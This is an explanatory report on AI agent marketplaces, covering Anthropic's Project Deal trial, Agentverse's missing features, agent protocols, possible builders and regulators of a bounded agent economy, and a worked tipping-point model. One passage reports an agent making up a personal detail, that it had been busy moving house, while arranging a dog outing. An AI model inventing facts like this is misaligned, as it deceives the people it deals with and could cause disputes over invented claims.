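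Anthropic acknowledges that it assigned the models at random but not the deals, so part of the estimated price difference may come from Opus finding better opportunities rather than bargaining harder. This hardly matters to an owner, because the better model leaves them with more money either way.

Anthropic also concludes, on thinner evidence, that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. That split could be due to chance, but with so few people it could also reflect a real preference for Opus. Average fairness ratings were nearly identical, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. But the scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, with 4 in the middle, so ratings of deals that were unfair in opposite directions could cancel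 out.

Nobody lost money by having Haiku as their agent, because Anthropic honoured only the run in which everyone had Opus. The bike's owner never had to sell it for $38. People might examine a bad deal more closely if they had to go through with it.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. After adjusting for those prices, the difference was about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. If this held elsewhere, people couldn't make up for a weak agent by giving it tougher instructions, even if everyone started with the same budget, as these employees did. But one small market among friendly colleagues is weak evidence, and Anthropic notes that other research has found instructions do matter.

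Some agents made things up. While arranging a day out for an employee's dog, one agent apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person chatting online. The outing still went ahead, but an invented detail about a bike's brakes would have caused a dispute.

### Traders with nowhere else to go

Project Deal didn't need a procedure for disputes because the buyers and sellers were colleagues, and anyone who failed to bring a promised snowboard would have had to explain it at work. Anthropic says it didn't try to make the market competitive or adversarial. It also chose participants from volunteers who were unusually willing to trust an AI model, and gave them the money to spend.

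The agents in both experiments could trade only in their assigned market. Haiku couldn't list the bike on another website when the bids were low, and a Magentic customer couldn't ring the restaurant. Simulations such as *Agent Bazaar* (2026) have the same limitation. These markets show that agents can find each other, bargain and pay, and they are good for comparing rules or models. But an organiser can't learn from them whether anyone would use the market if the same goods were for sale elsewhere.

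Customers chose the web over PersonaLink. This is one case from the 1990s, with much weaker agents, so it isn't a forecast. But PersonaLink is the only one of these markets in which customers spent their own money and could easily go elsewhere.

### What Agentverse still lacked

Fetch.ai's Agentverse is a public platform where developers can host agents, list them in a directory and let them charge for their work. Dey and Viradecha (2026) report in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* that the directory contained more than 36,000 agents in early 2026. Any developer can register an agent without approval. Agents can pay each other by card through Stripe, in a dollar stablecoin or in the platform's own token, so Agentverse already has the payment layer that Petrova and colleagues consider essential.

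Dey and Viradecha tested the platform's interface, which had about 204 documented functions. They found that 29 worked with a standard login and another 15 needed extra credentials or information. Many of the newer functions existed only in the documentation. They then listed 62 missing capabilities, eight of them economic:

- Buyers saw a single star rating, with no separate scores for qualities such as reliability or safety.
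- Nothing enforced a seller's promises about its service.
- Nobody arbitrated when a seller failed to deliver.
- There was no insurance against an agent's mistakes.
- There was no register of checks on who operated an agent and for what purpose.
- Sellers lacked a record of their earnings, automatic pricing and a way to borrow computing power against future income.

The platform had other gaps that would matter to a trader. It kept only recent logs of what an agent had done, so evidence for a dispute could disappear. Agents under the same account shared passwords and other secrets, so someone who took over one agent might be able to use another's. A search returned at most 10,000 results, and broad terms such as "news" reached that limit. Longer lists might not help much, since Magentic's assistants performed poorly with a hundred results.

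The total of 62 overstates how far Agentverse was from a working market. Dey and Viradecha compared it with large cloud computing services, so the total includes missing databases and missing tools for testing code. They studied one platform at one point in time and didn't measure how much its agents traded. A directory of 36,000 agents could have very few customers, as the registrations on public blockchains showed.

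They rate better reputation scores and enforceable service promises as high priorities, dispute resolution as medium and insurance as low. That order may suit developers who sell cheap services, but a mortgage lender buying a flood-risk report would probably put dispute resolution first. If the report was wrong, the lender could leave a one-star rating, but the seller could register a new agent the same day.

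## Who would build a separate agent economy?

By December 2026, none of the likely builders had announced a separate agent economy of the kind Tomašev and colleagues propose. Companies and public bodies had done a lot of work on common rules for agents, but nearly all of it aimed at interoperability, which lets agents deal more easily with ordinary businesses and each other and tends to make an agent economy more open. A separate economy would also need someone able to keep agents out and limit how much money crossed its boundary.

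The possible builders have different reasons to try and very different powers:

| Possible builder | What it would gain | What it could enforce | Whom it could exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies and large platforms | Customers, a share of sales, data about demand | Limits on their own agents, terms for trade on their own sites | Rivals' agents and sellers that refuse the terms |
| Payment networks | Fees on agents' purchases, less fraud | Conditions for every payment they carry | Agents and merchants that break the rules, but only from that network |
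| Standards bodies | Wider use of their members' technology | Very little, since firms can ignore a standard | Almost nobody, if the standard is open |
| Governments | Protection from crashes and fraud | Laws, backed by fines and courts | Any agent or firm within their jurisdiction |
| Public research programmes | Knowledge and tools | Conditions attached to grants | Applicants, and agents in their own tests |

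### AI companies and large platforms

On 6 October 2026, Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents for businesses, announced an open standard called the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy". Their partners included Walmart, Shopify and Stripe, according to *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026).

The Personal Agent Protocol's website gives the example of a hotel that publishes a small file telling agents how to connect. The hotel might let any agent search for rooms, but show a guest's reservations only after the guest signs in on the hotel's own page, and take a booking only with the guest's approval. It can also block agents it doesn't want. Without a standard like this, a business usually has to choose between blocking an agent and letting it log in as the customer, able to do anything the customer can.

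Meta had an obvious reason to want such a standard, since Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, about two weeks earlier. Walmart may hope to win customers whose agents Amazon blocks.

Sierra published a draft later in October and announced 35 more partners. By mid-November version 1.0 was out and the number of partners had passed 100, according to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Sierra had announced that every Shopify store would publish the necessary file automatically. The files at three stores checked on 17 November still followed version 0.4, so an agent built only for version 1.0 can't use them. Payments tied to a user's approval were still only planned.

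Poppy lets each business set a boundary around its own accounts, but it doesn't set one around agents' trade as a whole. It would probably make that trade more permeable by getting more agents into more shops.

Platforms also compete to be the place where a user's request starts. In June 2026 Google and Microsoft backed Agentic Resource Discovery, an open draft standard for how agents find and verify tools online (Southern, 2026, *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec*). Anthropic and OpenAI weren't among the initial supporters. According to 李's *谷歌微软联手推新协议，传统科技巨头借标准战围堵Anthropic和OpenAI*, a Chinese account of reporting by the news site The Information, each side wants its own product to be the main entry point to a company's AI tools.

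Google's Universal Commerce Protocol is an open standard for shopping through AI assistants. *Shopping Protocols for AI Agents* points out that it complements Google's advertising business at a time when the company is testing ads in chatbots. A company with these commercial aims has good reasons to set rules for agents, but it wants them to buy more.

In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Neely (2026) expects the profits from an open standard to go to whoever runs discovery, sets the default permissions or sees what happens in each session. Most customers will accept the defaults, so the company that chooses them effectively sets the rules. This is a business adviser's forecast, made when the protocol was three days old, but it fits how companies have been competing over entry points.

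A platform might still build a bounded economy if it could profit from it. Many online games sell a currency that players can't turn back into dollars, and a platform could sell agent credits on the same terms. But outside sellers would want money they could use to pay wages, so to attract them the platform would have to let them exchange credits for dollars. It would also have little reason to care whether a crash in its market hurt people who weren't its customers.

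### Payment networks

A card network can enforce the same rules in many shops, because banks and merchants must accept its terms to use it. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an agent prove its identity to a merchant. Microsoft, Stripe, Shopify and the payment company Worldpay have joined it. Dina reports that Visa connected to ChatGPT in June so that agents could buy from about 175 million merchants.

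Visa's protocol and Poppy mostly do different jobs. According to poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), an unofficial guide, Visa's protocol establishes who the agent is, while Poppy covers what the customer has allowed it to do. A shop could use both for the same sale. Dina calls Visa's protocol a rival to Poppy, although Stripe and Shopify support both.

Payment companies would earn fees on agents' purchases, and they want to keep fraud down. The documentation for AP2, Google's standard for signed purchase mandates, warns that if each large retailer or payment provider had its own payment system, users' agents would work with only some merchants, and small merchants would struggle to afford all the integrations. Fraud would also be harder to detect, because nobody could collect common signals from all agents' transactions.

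A shared system would also let a network apply one limit to all agents. In a crash, for instance, it could decline every purchase above $50 from an identified agent. But the network would lose fees, and agents with stablecoins could pay another way. AP2's mandates and Visa's identity checks apply to one customer or one agent at a time. They protect the cardholder and the shop, but they would do little to stop a price collapse from spreading if every purchase was properly authorised.

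### Standards bodies

Rival AI companies have moved many of their shared tools to the Agentic AI Foundation, which launched in December 2025. These include the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different developers exchange messages. A2A joined in August, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

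By October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had ten projects, with new contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Hugging Face. Alibaba's contribution, OpenSandbox, is a safe place to run agents and is unrelated to sandbox economies. In a separate announcement that month, the foundation (2026) put its membership at 305 organisations, including Ant Group and Royal Bank of Canada. In November, according to PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026), AI rivals were working together on protocols to make sure agents can communicate.

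A foundation can decide what its standards contain, but it can't make anyone follow them. It also can't easily keep anyone out, because an openly licensed protocol is available to any company, including one whose agents cheat.

The foundation's members benefit when agents trade more, which could be a problem. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues warn that if standards remove nearly all the difficulty of connecting agents, the agent economy could become complex very quickly, before anyone has built the safety systems it needs. They describe protocols such as MCP and A2A as a critical enabler of AGI emerging from a group of agents. Google introduced A2A, which makes it easier for agents to work together, although researchers in another part of the company proposed insulating the markets where they do so.

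A designed economy would need standards too, since its gatekeeper would have to identify agents and read their messages. But the standards work just as well without a gatekeeper, and so far companies have adopted them that way.

### Governments

If a crash among agents spread to banks or pension funds, a government would face the cost of a rescue and a fall in tax revenue. It therefore has a stronger motive to contain such a crash than any company whose own customers were unharmed. It also has the most authority, because it can impose rules on everyone within its borders.

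Government work on agents in 2026 was mostly advisory. In February the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, so they can decide whether to use the results. The initiative is meant to make agents interoperable and secure, and doesn't set up a market for them.

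Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January. It advises companies to limit the tools and data that an agent can use and to have people approve important actions. A company that followed this advice would put a boundary around each of its agents, but the framework is voluntary and doesn't limit what agents from different companies can buy from each other.

Industry has moved before the US government on agent payments. A 40-member industry body governs a standard that agents use to spend money, and the government has issued no rules of its own, according to International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026).

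A government could go much further and require a licence for any agent that spends money, or have its central bank run the exchange between agent credits and ordinary currency. Its main problem would be that agents can trade abroad, as Swedish share traders did to avoid a tax. If the government found out that a local firm had sent its agents to an unapproved foreign market, it could still punish the firm.

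### Public research programmes

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £50 million programme, Scaling Trust, that funds research into how AI agents could securely negotiate with each other and verify each other's claims on people's behalf. ARIA can set conditions for its grants, but it can't make a shop or a bank use what the researchers produce. Like the industry protocols, the programme would help agents deal with strangers, which could make open growth safer but wouldn't contain it.

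Even so, a research programme may be the most plausible builder of a *small* bounded economy. It doesn't need to make a profit, it can pay people to take part, and its organisers would learn something even if the market failed. Keeping the market running after the grant ends would be harder. The Agentcities network depended on new projects for regular upgrades, and a market that people relied on would need steadier funding.

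### Licences, approved platforms and records

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) makes a legal and economic case for government involvement. Markets rely on institutions that were built for humans. As early as the fourth century BC, for example, the Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames on its subjects to make them easier to tax and conscript. Today a firm has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, which makes others more willing to sign contracts with it. AI agents have no comparable system.

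One solution is to register every agent to a person or organisation that is legally responsible for everything it does. But Hadfield and Koh point out that the law rarely holds people liable for things they couldn't foresee or control, and that users are giving agents increasingly general instructions, such as "go make $1 million". If an agent with that instruction committed a fraud its owner never imagined, a court might hesitate to hold the owner liable.

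Another is to treat the agent somewhat like a corporation. It could be sued in its own name, and a court could seize its assets to pay damages. Hadfield and Koh note that such a regime would affect how developers design and deploy agents. The agent would also need to have assets. A compulsory deposit, like the one Tomašev and colleagues propose for high-stakes work, could supply them, though an agent with only $800 could still do far more damage than that.

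Hadfield and Koh also think governments may want minimum standards for how developers train and test agents, and that some agents may need the equivalent of an occupational licence. A mortgage lender's agent might have to pass tests in finance before it could approve a loan, much as a doctor has to qualify before treating patients. Some agents might be too dangerous to allow into the market.

They also suggest that developers may have to build some agents to trade only on approved platforms, where others can monitor them. This suggestion comes closest to a bounded economy. If a government confined lending agents to five approved marketplaces, it would control who entered and how they traded without building a marketplace itself. Money could still flow freely in and out, so the government would need a separate rule to limit permeability.

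Records of past behaviour would help traders decide whom to trust, but it isn't clear how long to keep them. A permanent blacklist might be too harsh for an agent that once broke a contract by accident. Long records can also push all the business to a few established agents, which makes it hard for a good newcomer to get started. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which cooperation always breaks down if traders can tamper with their records and stay in the market for a long time. Whoever keeps the records therefore has to make them hard to fake and decide how long a breach should count against an agent.

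Hadfield and Koh wrote their chapter mainly to interest economists in these questions, and they leave most of the details open. They make a good case that agents need legal institutions, but this is a weaker claim than saying that agents need their own economy.

### What regulators don't know

Hadfield and Koh argue that regulators can't assess the most advanced AI models the way they assess cars and drugs. A regulator can crash-test a car without knowing how the factory works, and it can use published science to judge a drug. But researchers don't fully understand how the most advanced models turn their training into behaviour, and the companies that build them keep much of the training secret. Government and university laboratories can't afford to train their own copies. Smaller models that anyone can download are a poor substitute because they don't behave like the largest ones.

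To judge whether an agent was safe enough for a licence, a regulator would therefore need access to internal information from the company that made its model. Regulators in other fields have similar access, as when inspectors visit drug factories or tax authorities demand a firm's accounts. But in those cases the government has already decided what firms must do, so it knows what to ask for. With AI, the government needs the information to decide whether and how to regulate.

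Companies might also be selective about what they share. Hadfield and Koh compare this to how banks tend to game stress tests, in which regulators check whether a bank could survive a crisis. A government could reduce the problem by requiring companies to report incidents and inspecting them without warning. But its inspectors would still need to know what to look for, and many of the people with that knowledge work for the companies.

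AI companies have an advantage in building a separate agent economy because they know their own agents best. That knowledge also makes it risky to rely on them, because outsiders would struggle to tell a necessary safety rule from an unnecessary one that keeps out a competitor.

### Who controls the enforcer?

A designed economy needs someone to run the register, judge disputes, stop trading in a crisis and set the limit on withdrawals. Whoever holds all these powers effectively controls the market.

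Suppose the company that issues safety certificates also owns an agent that sells flood-risk reports. It could delay a rival's certificate for a month and take the rival's customers. If it set the secret triggers for trading halts, its agents could sell before a halt stopped everyone else from selling. It could also benefit from running the market without breaking any rules. Neely points out that a company that sees sessions across many businesses learns patterns of demand that none of those businesses can see alone, which it could use to target advertising or charge some customers more.

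Colville (2026) warns in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that a few corporations could gain extraordinary power by controlling the agents that ordinary people use. That could also happen in an unplanned economy, so it isn't an argument against design in particular. But if one of those corporations also enforced the market's rules, customers could no longer escape it by switching agents.

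Public control has its own problems. A government could cut off a critic's agent by suspending its registration, and officials who depend on AI companies for expertise may come to share the companies' views. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that centralised oversight may also be impossible in a large system, because so many agents contribute to an outcome that it is hard to trace who was responsible.

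### Dividing the powers

One reply is that no single body has to do all the enforcing. In 2023, Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version of this called "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraud, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. Regulators compete to find cheaper or better methods, and the government checks their results and can withdraw their licences.

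Regulators might go easy on the companies that chose and paid them, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did. Whether they would depends on how much they would lose if the government caught them being lenient.

Suppose a private regulator makes $1 million a year and values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. Its future profits are then worth $9 million. If going easy on its clients would bring in an extra $300,000 this year, being strict is more profitable as long as leniency carries more than a 3.3% chance of losing its licence ($300,000 divided by $9 million). The government could therefore deter leniency without catching every lapse.

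But the government would need to recognise when a regulator was being lenient, and be willing to act. If there were only two regulators, closing one would leave half the market without supervision, and both would know that the government was unlikely to do it. A small agent economy might not support more than two. The government would also need enough independent knowledge of AI to check a regulator's work, so private regulators reduce the knowledge problem but don't remove it.

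Rival AI companies could supply some of that knowledge. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were close to a deal to test each other's models, according to *‘Dogs and Cats Living Together’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Each has the skills to find faults in the other's models and some reason to look for them. But both have an interest in avoiding costly rules, so their tests would be more useful as evidence for a regulator than as a replacement for one.

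Some powers are easier to divide than others. Several firms could certify agents or settle disputes, and traders could choose among them. But a trading halt has to reach every linked market at once, so someone must be able to order it alone, and an exchange limit fails if a second exchange offers a higher one. It would make more sense to divide these powers by stage, with one body setting the limits, another applying them, and a court reviewing what they had done. This would make abuse harder, but deciding to change the limits would take longer.

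### Motive and authority

Of the potential builders, only governments have both a strong motive to limit permeability and the authority to do it across a whole market. In 2026, NIST and Singapore used advice and voluntary standards, and neither proposed limiting how much money could pass between agents' markets and the human economy. They may reasonably have had more urgent concerns, since agents on public blockchains were spending so little.

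Large platforms and payment networks could enforce a boundary within their own systems, but they earn more when agents trade more. Their rules protect particular customers and businesses. The DeepMind researchers who proposed limiting permeability have the clearest interest in doing so, but they have no authority over the markets they describe. Google could try their design on a small scale, but the agent standards it has publicly backed connect agents to more tools, shops and other agents.

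## Who would join, and what would joining cost?

Most potential traders could stay outside a separate, designed agent economy, so it would need them to opt in, which means choosing to trade under its rules when they could still trade elsewhere. An agent's owner would have to weigh the burden of those rules against the benefit of dealing with other members. That benefit depends largely on how many others have joined.

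### What members give up

| Cost | Who pays | Who feels it most |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | The agent's owner, for the first test and every retest | Small owners, since a test may cost them as much as it costs a large company |
| Slower and dearer operation | Sellers, who pass some of the cost on, and buyers, who wait longer | Sellers of cheap or urgent services |
| Locked-up deposits | Sellers that take on high-stakes work | New firms that are short of cash |
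| Disclosure | Owners | Firms with secret methods, and people who want to trade anonymously |
| Lost trade with outsiders | Members, and the outsiders they used to deal with | Owners whose customers haven't joined |

Tomašev and colleagues note that safety checks can raise an agent's computing costs and slow its responses. The delay may matter more than the expense. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, the first seller to reply had a large advantage, so an agent that spent ten seconds checking its sources could lose the sale to one that didn't check. Tomašev and colleagues also want authorised overseers to be able to stop an agent mid-job. They would add procedures for resuming safely, but a mortgage lender with a deadline would still have to wait for its flood report.

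Disclosure would cover safety incidents, capability test results and the resources an agent uses. Investigators would also need logs of the agent's prompts and the tools it used. For a surveying firm that sells flood reports, those prompts may be most of its advantage over competitors. Tomašev and colleagues suggest scaling the disclosure rules to a company's size. This would help small firms, but a small firm's agent can still cause a large loss.

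Members would also depend on each other's conduct. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an organisation can control all the agents in its own system, but not all the agents in an environment it shares with others. Even under agreed rules, the participants' different incentives can cause new failures.

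### Who gains from verified partners

Verified partners are most valuable to a principal that can't easily check the work and would lose a lot if it was wrong. Suppose verification reduces the share of made-up reports from 2% to 0.5%. If a false flood report costs a lender $20,000, verification saves the lender an average of $300 per report. A buyer that loses $1 to a false price from a data service would save an average of 1.5 cents per price, which wouldn't pay for much checking. A hospital that buys from strangers would be in much the same position as the lender. A retailer whose agents use the same ten suppliers every week would gain little because it already knows them.

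Among sellers, good but unknown agents have the most to gain from joining. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) predicts that buyers' uncertainty will especially hurt new agents, which have little public record. They may get less work and so fewer chances to learn from it. Benchmark scores are a limited substitute for a record, since they don't always predict how well an agent will do on real jobs. A certificate could help such an agent win its first customers, but its owner may be the least able to afford one.

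### Why careful agents could lose out

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) imagines a planning agent that finds another agent in a registry and hires it to summarise part of a contract. The summary is well organised but wrong. The planning agent couldn't have known this when hiring, because a careless seller can advertise the same skill as a careful one.

The economist George Akerlof analysed this problem in 1970 using the example of used cars, where the "lemons" are bad cars that buyers can't tell from good ones. Suppose half of the agents that sell flood reports are careful. A careful report costs $9 to produce and is worth $12 to a lender, while a careless one costs $2 and is worth $4. Lenders that can't tell them apart will pay at most $8, the average of the two values. Careful sellers lose $1 per report at that price, so they leave or stop being careful. Lenders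 then come to expect careless work and pay no more than $4. Nobody sells careful reports any more, even though each one would have produced a gain of $3 for the buyer and seller to share.

This is adverse selection, in which better sellers leave because buyers can't see that they are better. Tomašev and colleagues hope certified agents could charge higher prices, which are meant to prevent this. In the example, a careful seller could pay $1 per report for certification and make a profit at any price above $10. But a careless seller with the same certificate would profit even more, since its reports cost only $2. So the certificate works only if careless agents fail the test or have to pay much more to pass it. Tomašev and colleagues admit that it isn't always possible to estimate the costs and risks of complex tasks in advance, which would make such a test hard to design.

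Joining the ERC-8004 blockchain registry is almost free, and few of its entries are working agents. Xiong and colleagues found that 48% of the registrations on Ethereum came from batch transactions, the largest of which registered 182 agents at once. Anyone can meet the entry requirement, so a buyer learns almost nothing about an agent from its membership. The standard also describes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, which might have helped buyers identify good sellers, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed launch of it by mid-May 2026 on the three main networks they studied.

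A certificate can be useful even if it reveals only some information about an AI system. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, ran an experiment in which people could delegate decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, to one of ten AI systems. Some participants saw each system's accuracy score but not the quality of its data. The score helped them avoid bad systems, and the benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, but it was smaller when most systems were bad.

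Even participants with full information, who saw both scores, delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with delegating everything. The buyers in this experiment were people. An agent could read every certificate on offer, but its principal would still have to decide whether to let it join.

### Helmets and whales

The value of joining also depends on how many others join. Tomašev and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling when they call permeability a collective property. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), Schelling studied either-or choices in which people's payoffs depend on how many others choose each option. Ice hockey players had kept playing without helmets even after one of them suffered a serious head injury. One player admitted that this was foolish but said he went without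 a helmet "because the other guys don't" wear one. He thought everyone would wear a helmet without complaint if the league required it.

Sometimes people only need help to switch together. Once enough people are on daylight saving time, the rest want to join them, and nobody wants to switch back alone. A limit on whaling is harder to maintain. If most ships obey it, a ship that ignores it can catch more whales, so the agreement needs permanent enforcement. Schelling asks how many people must cooperate before the cooperators are better off than if nobody cooperated. In the whaling case, even a group that large can break up, because each member would do better by leaving.

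An agent economy could work like daylight saving time or like whaling, depending on whether its benefits go only to members.

### A worked example

Neither Schelling nor Tomašev and colleagues quantify agents' decisions to join, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose there are many identical traders, each equally likely to want to deal with any other. Ordinary trade is worth 1 to a trader who can deal with everyone. Trade between members is worth s = 1.2, because members have less fraud to worry about. Joining costs c, and a share n of the traders has joined.

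If members and outsiders can't trade with each other, a member earns sn − c and an outsider earns 1 − n. Joining pays when

n > (1 + c) / (1 + s).

If members and outsiders can trade, a member earns sn + (1 − n) − c and an outsider earns 1. Joining pays when

n > c / (s − 1).

These are the tipping points, the shares of members above which joining pays for everyone else. Below them, members would do better to leave.

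| Cost of joining | Tipping point if closed to outsiders | Tipping point if open to outsiders | What each trader earns if everyone joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48% | 25% | 1.15 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 50% | 1.10 |
| 0.15 | 52% | 75% | 1.05 |
| 0.25 | 57% | never tips | 0.95 |

The open economy has a lower tipping point than the closed one when joining is cheap, because its members can keep their old customers. When joining is expensive, the closed economy has the lower tipping point, but only because outsiders become worse off as they lose trading partners.

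If joining costs more than 0.2, safer trade isn't worth it, so nobody joins the open economy, which is the right result. The closed economy can still keep everyone in. At a cost of 0.25, each member earns 0.95, less than the 1 they earned before the economy existed. But a trader who left alone would earn nothing, since there would be nobody outside to trade with. Schelling describes how people can get trapped like this, each waiting for the others to move first.

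The closed economy is also much harder to start than its tipping point suggests. At a joining cost of 0.05, the first member of the open economy gives up 0.05, while the first member of the closed one gives up 1.05, because it also loses all its ordinary trade. At 50% membership, just past the closed economy's tipping point, members earn 0.55 and outsiders 0.50, about half of the 1 they earned before. Members don't get back to 1 until about 88% of traders have joined. An economy designed to contain crashes would have to restrict trade across its boundary, which would move it towards the closed version.

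### Changing the assumptions

Real traders deal with some partners far more than others. If lenders and surveyors did 80% of their trade among themselves, they could all join an open economy at a cost of 0.05 and earn 1.11 each, even if they were a tiny share of all traders. An owner's payoff from joining depends on how many of its *own* partners have joined, so a designer should start with one industry instead of recruiting a few members from each.

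Traders also differ in size. A $5,000 certificate costs 5% of the yearly trading income of an owner who makes $100,000, but 25% for an owner who makes $20,000. The smaller owner would stay out of an open economy even if everyone else had joined. Deposits also add to the cost of joining. The $800 deposit in the earlier flood-report example took $8 of a $50 monthly profit, a joining cost of 0.16 before any other expense. That alone would put the open economy's tipping point at 80%.

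Letting cheats in could shrink the bonus for trade between members. If that trade were worth only 1.04, an open economy with a joining cost of 0.05 would never tip. Raising the entry fee for everyone might not solve this, because it could also keep out honest traders, so entry has to be hard for cheats in particular.

An owner might also run one agent inside a closed economy and another outside it. That would restore most of the lost trade, but problems could again cross the boundary, so a ban on trading with outsiders would have to apply to owners as well as agents.

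The most important assumption is that only members benefit. Suppose instead that preventing crashes is worth 0.1 to every trader, including outsiders, if everyone joins, and proportionally less if only some do. At a joining cost of 0.25, each trader would earn 1.05 if everyone joined an open economy, which is more than if nobody had. But a trader who left would save the 0.25, lose only the 0.2 from safer trade and keep almost all the protection against crashes. It would earn about 1.1, and others would have the same reason to leave.

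This is the whaling problem, and it affects the strongest argument for a separate economy, which is that it could prevent a crash. Members keep most of the benefit of avoiding fraud in their own deals, so they might join voluntarily. But preventing a crash also benefits people who never joined, so an economy built for that purpose would probably need enforcement for as long as it lasted.

### Aave Arc

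Aave is a lending service on public blockchains. People deposit crypto tokens in a shared pool, and others put up collateral to borrow from it. In January 2022, Aave opened a separate pool, Aave Arc, for vetted institutions only. Aave said that several financial technology companies, hedge funds and family offices wanted a version that met their internal requirements. Thirty institutions had approval at launch, when Aave as a whole held about $14.45 billion, according to Blockworks' *Aave Arc to Provide 30 Financial Institutions Access to Private Pools*.

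Arc's deposits grew from about $6 million to nearly $8 million, then fell to almost nothing in November 2022, according to dvrij's forum post in *Aave Arc*. At its peak, Arc held less than 0.1% of what Aave had held when Arc launched. dvrij suspected that only one or two institutions had really used Arc. By March 2025, Aave had $28 billion in deposits, according to DL News' *Aave targets institutions and $19bn real-world asset market with new ‘Horizon’ initiative*.

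Fireblocks, which vetted members, required a rigorous identity check. Arc also offered only four tokens, fewer than the open version, as Ledger Insights reported. In return, members could deal with verified partners, but there were at most 29 of them. This is roughly what the model predicts for a closed market far below its tipping point.

However, commenters on dvrij's post also blamed other developments in 2022, namely rising interest rates, hacks that damaged confidence in crypto lending, and better services for institutions from Coinbase and others. One said that Arc's main problem was a shortage of lenders, not borrowers. This fits the closed-market explanation, since ordinary Aave users had plenty to lend but couldn't enter. Some of the institutions may also have been barred from the open pool by their own rules, so without Arc they would have stayed out altogether.

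Aave's next attempt, Horizon, lets anyone lend, but only qualified institutions can put up collateral and borrow. The collateral consists of tokens that represent conventional assets such as US Treasury funds. BlockEden.xyz's *Aave Horizon Hits $550M as Institutional RWA Lending Finds Product-Market Fit* (2026) credits this design for Horizon's growth. Dune's *The rise of composable RWA* (2026) found $161 million of such tokens on Horizon in April 2026. The $550 million figure probably also includes the money that lenders supplied.

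By either count, Horizon held at least 20 times as much as Arc did at its peak. The design doesn't account for the whole difference, because regulation had also become more favorable and institutions more interested in crypto. Open venues still held more of these assets. Dune counted $957 million on Morpho, a rival lending service that doesn't vet its users, and $929 million in the rest of Aave.

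### The UK's regulatory sandbox

The regulatory sandbox run by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) offers a more encouraging example of voluntary entry. The scheme, the first of its kind, lets firms test products under supervision. Firms made 629 applications between 2016 and the end of 2023, and the regulator accepted 172, according to figures released under a freedom of information request (FCA, 2026). Applications rose from 52 in the year to March 2025 to 142 in the following year. The regulator accepted 14 of those 142, though some decisions may still have been pending.

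The sandbox is easier to join than Arc because firms that enter it can still deal with anyone and don't need other members to benefit. A firm could gain from the regulator's advice, or from the reassurance that supervision gives investors, even if it was the only one there.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering a regulatory sandbox and were 50% more likely to raise any. Their earlier working paper, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), reports larger gains for smaller and younger firms, and an increase in first-time and foreign investors. These investors would have found it hardest to judge a firm for themselves, so the sandbox may have worked partly by signalling a firm's quality. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law benefited less, probably because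 they needed the regulator's guidance less.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan are more sceptical in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (2022). They matched sandbox firms with similar firms outside it, using 46 pairs to study company accounts and 38 to study fundraising. The sandbox firms did better than their matches but no better after entry than before it. This suggests that the FCA chose firms that were already stronger, and that the sandbox may not have improved them. But the samples were small, so the researchers could have missed a moderate improvement.

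Hellmann and colleagues also found that after a firm entered the sandbox, more new firms started up in its industry and raised more money. If a regulator lets one crowdfunding platform's investors certify themselves through an online quiz, for example, other platforms can expect similar treatment. This helps the industry, but it also gives each firm a reason to wait for another to enter the sandbox first.

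The FCA's more recent report, *Innovation insights*, says that the firms seeking sandbox support are early-stage ones. A designed agent economy might likewise attract new sellers first. Those sellers would need buyers, but large buyers that already know their suppliers would have less reason to join.

### What could change the choice?

A benefit that doesn't depend on the number of members would make the group easier to start. In the open version of the model, when joining costs 0.15, a benefit of 0.1 lowers the tipping point from 75% to 25%. If the benefit covers the full cost, joining is worthwhile even for the first member.

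Protection from liability could be such a benefit. A government might cap the damages that an owner has to pay if its agent causes harm while following the economy's rules. The cap would be valuable to a large bank but would mean little to a shell company with $800, because nobody could collect more than that from it anyway. It would therefore attract owners who have a lot to lose and fail to attract some of those whose agents most need checking. It would also leave victims worse off. If the cap was $50,000 and a false flood report cost a family $200,000, the family would bear $150,000 of the loss.

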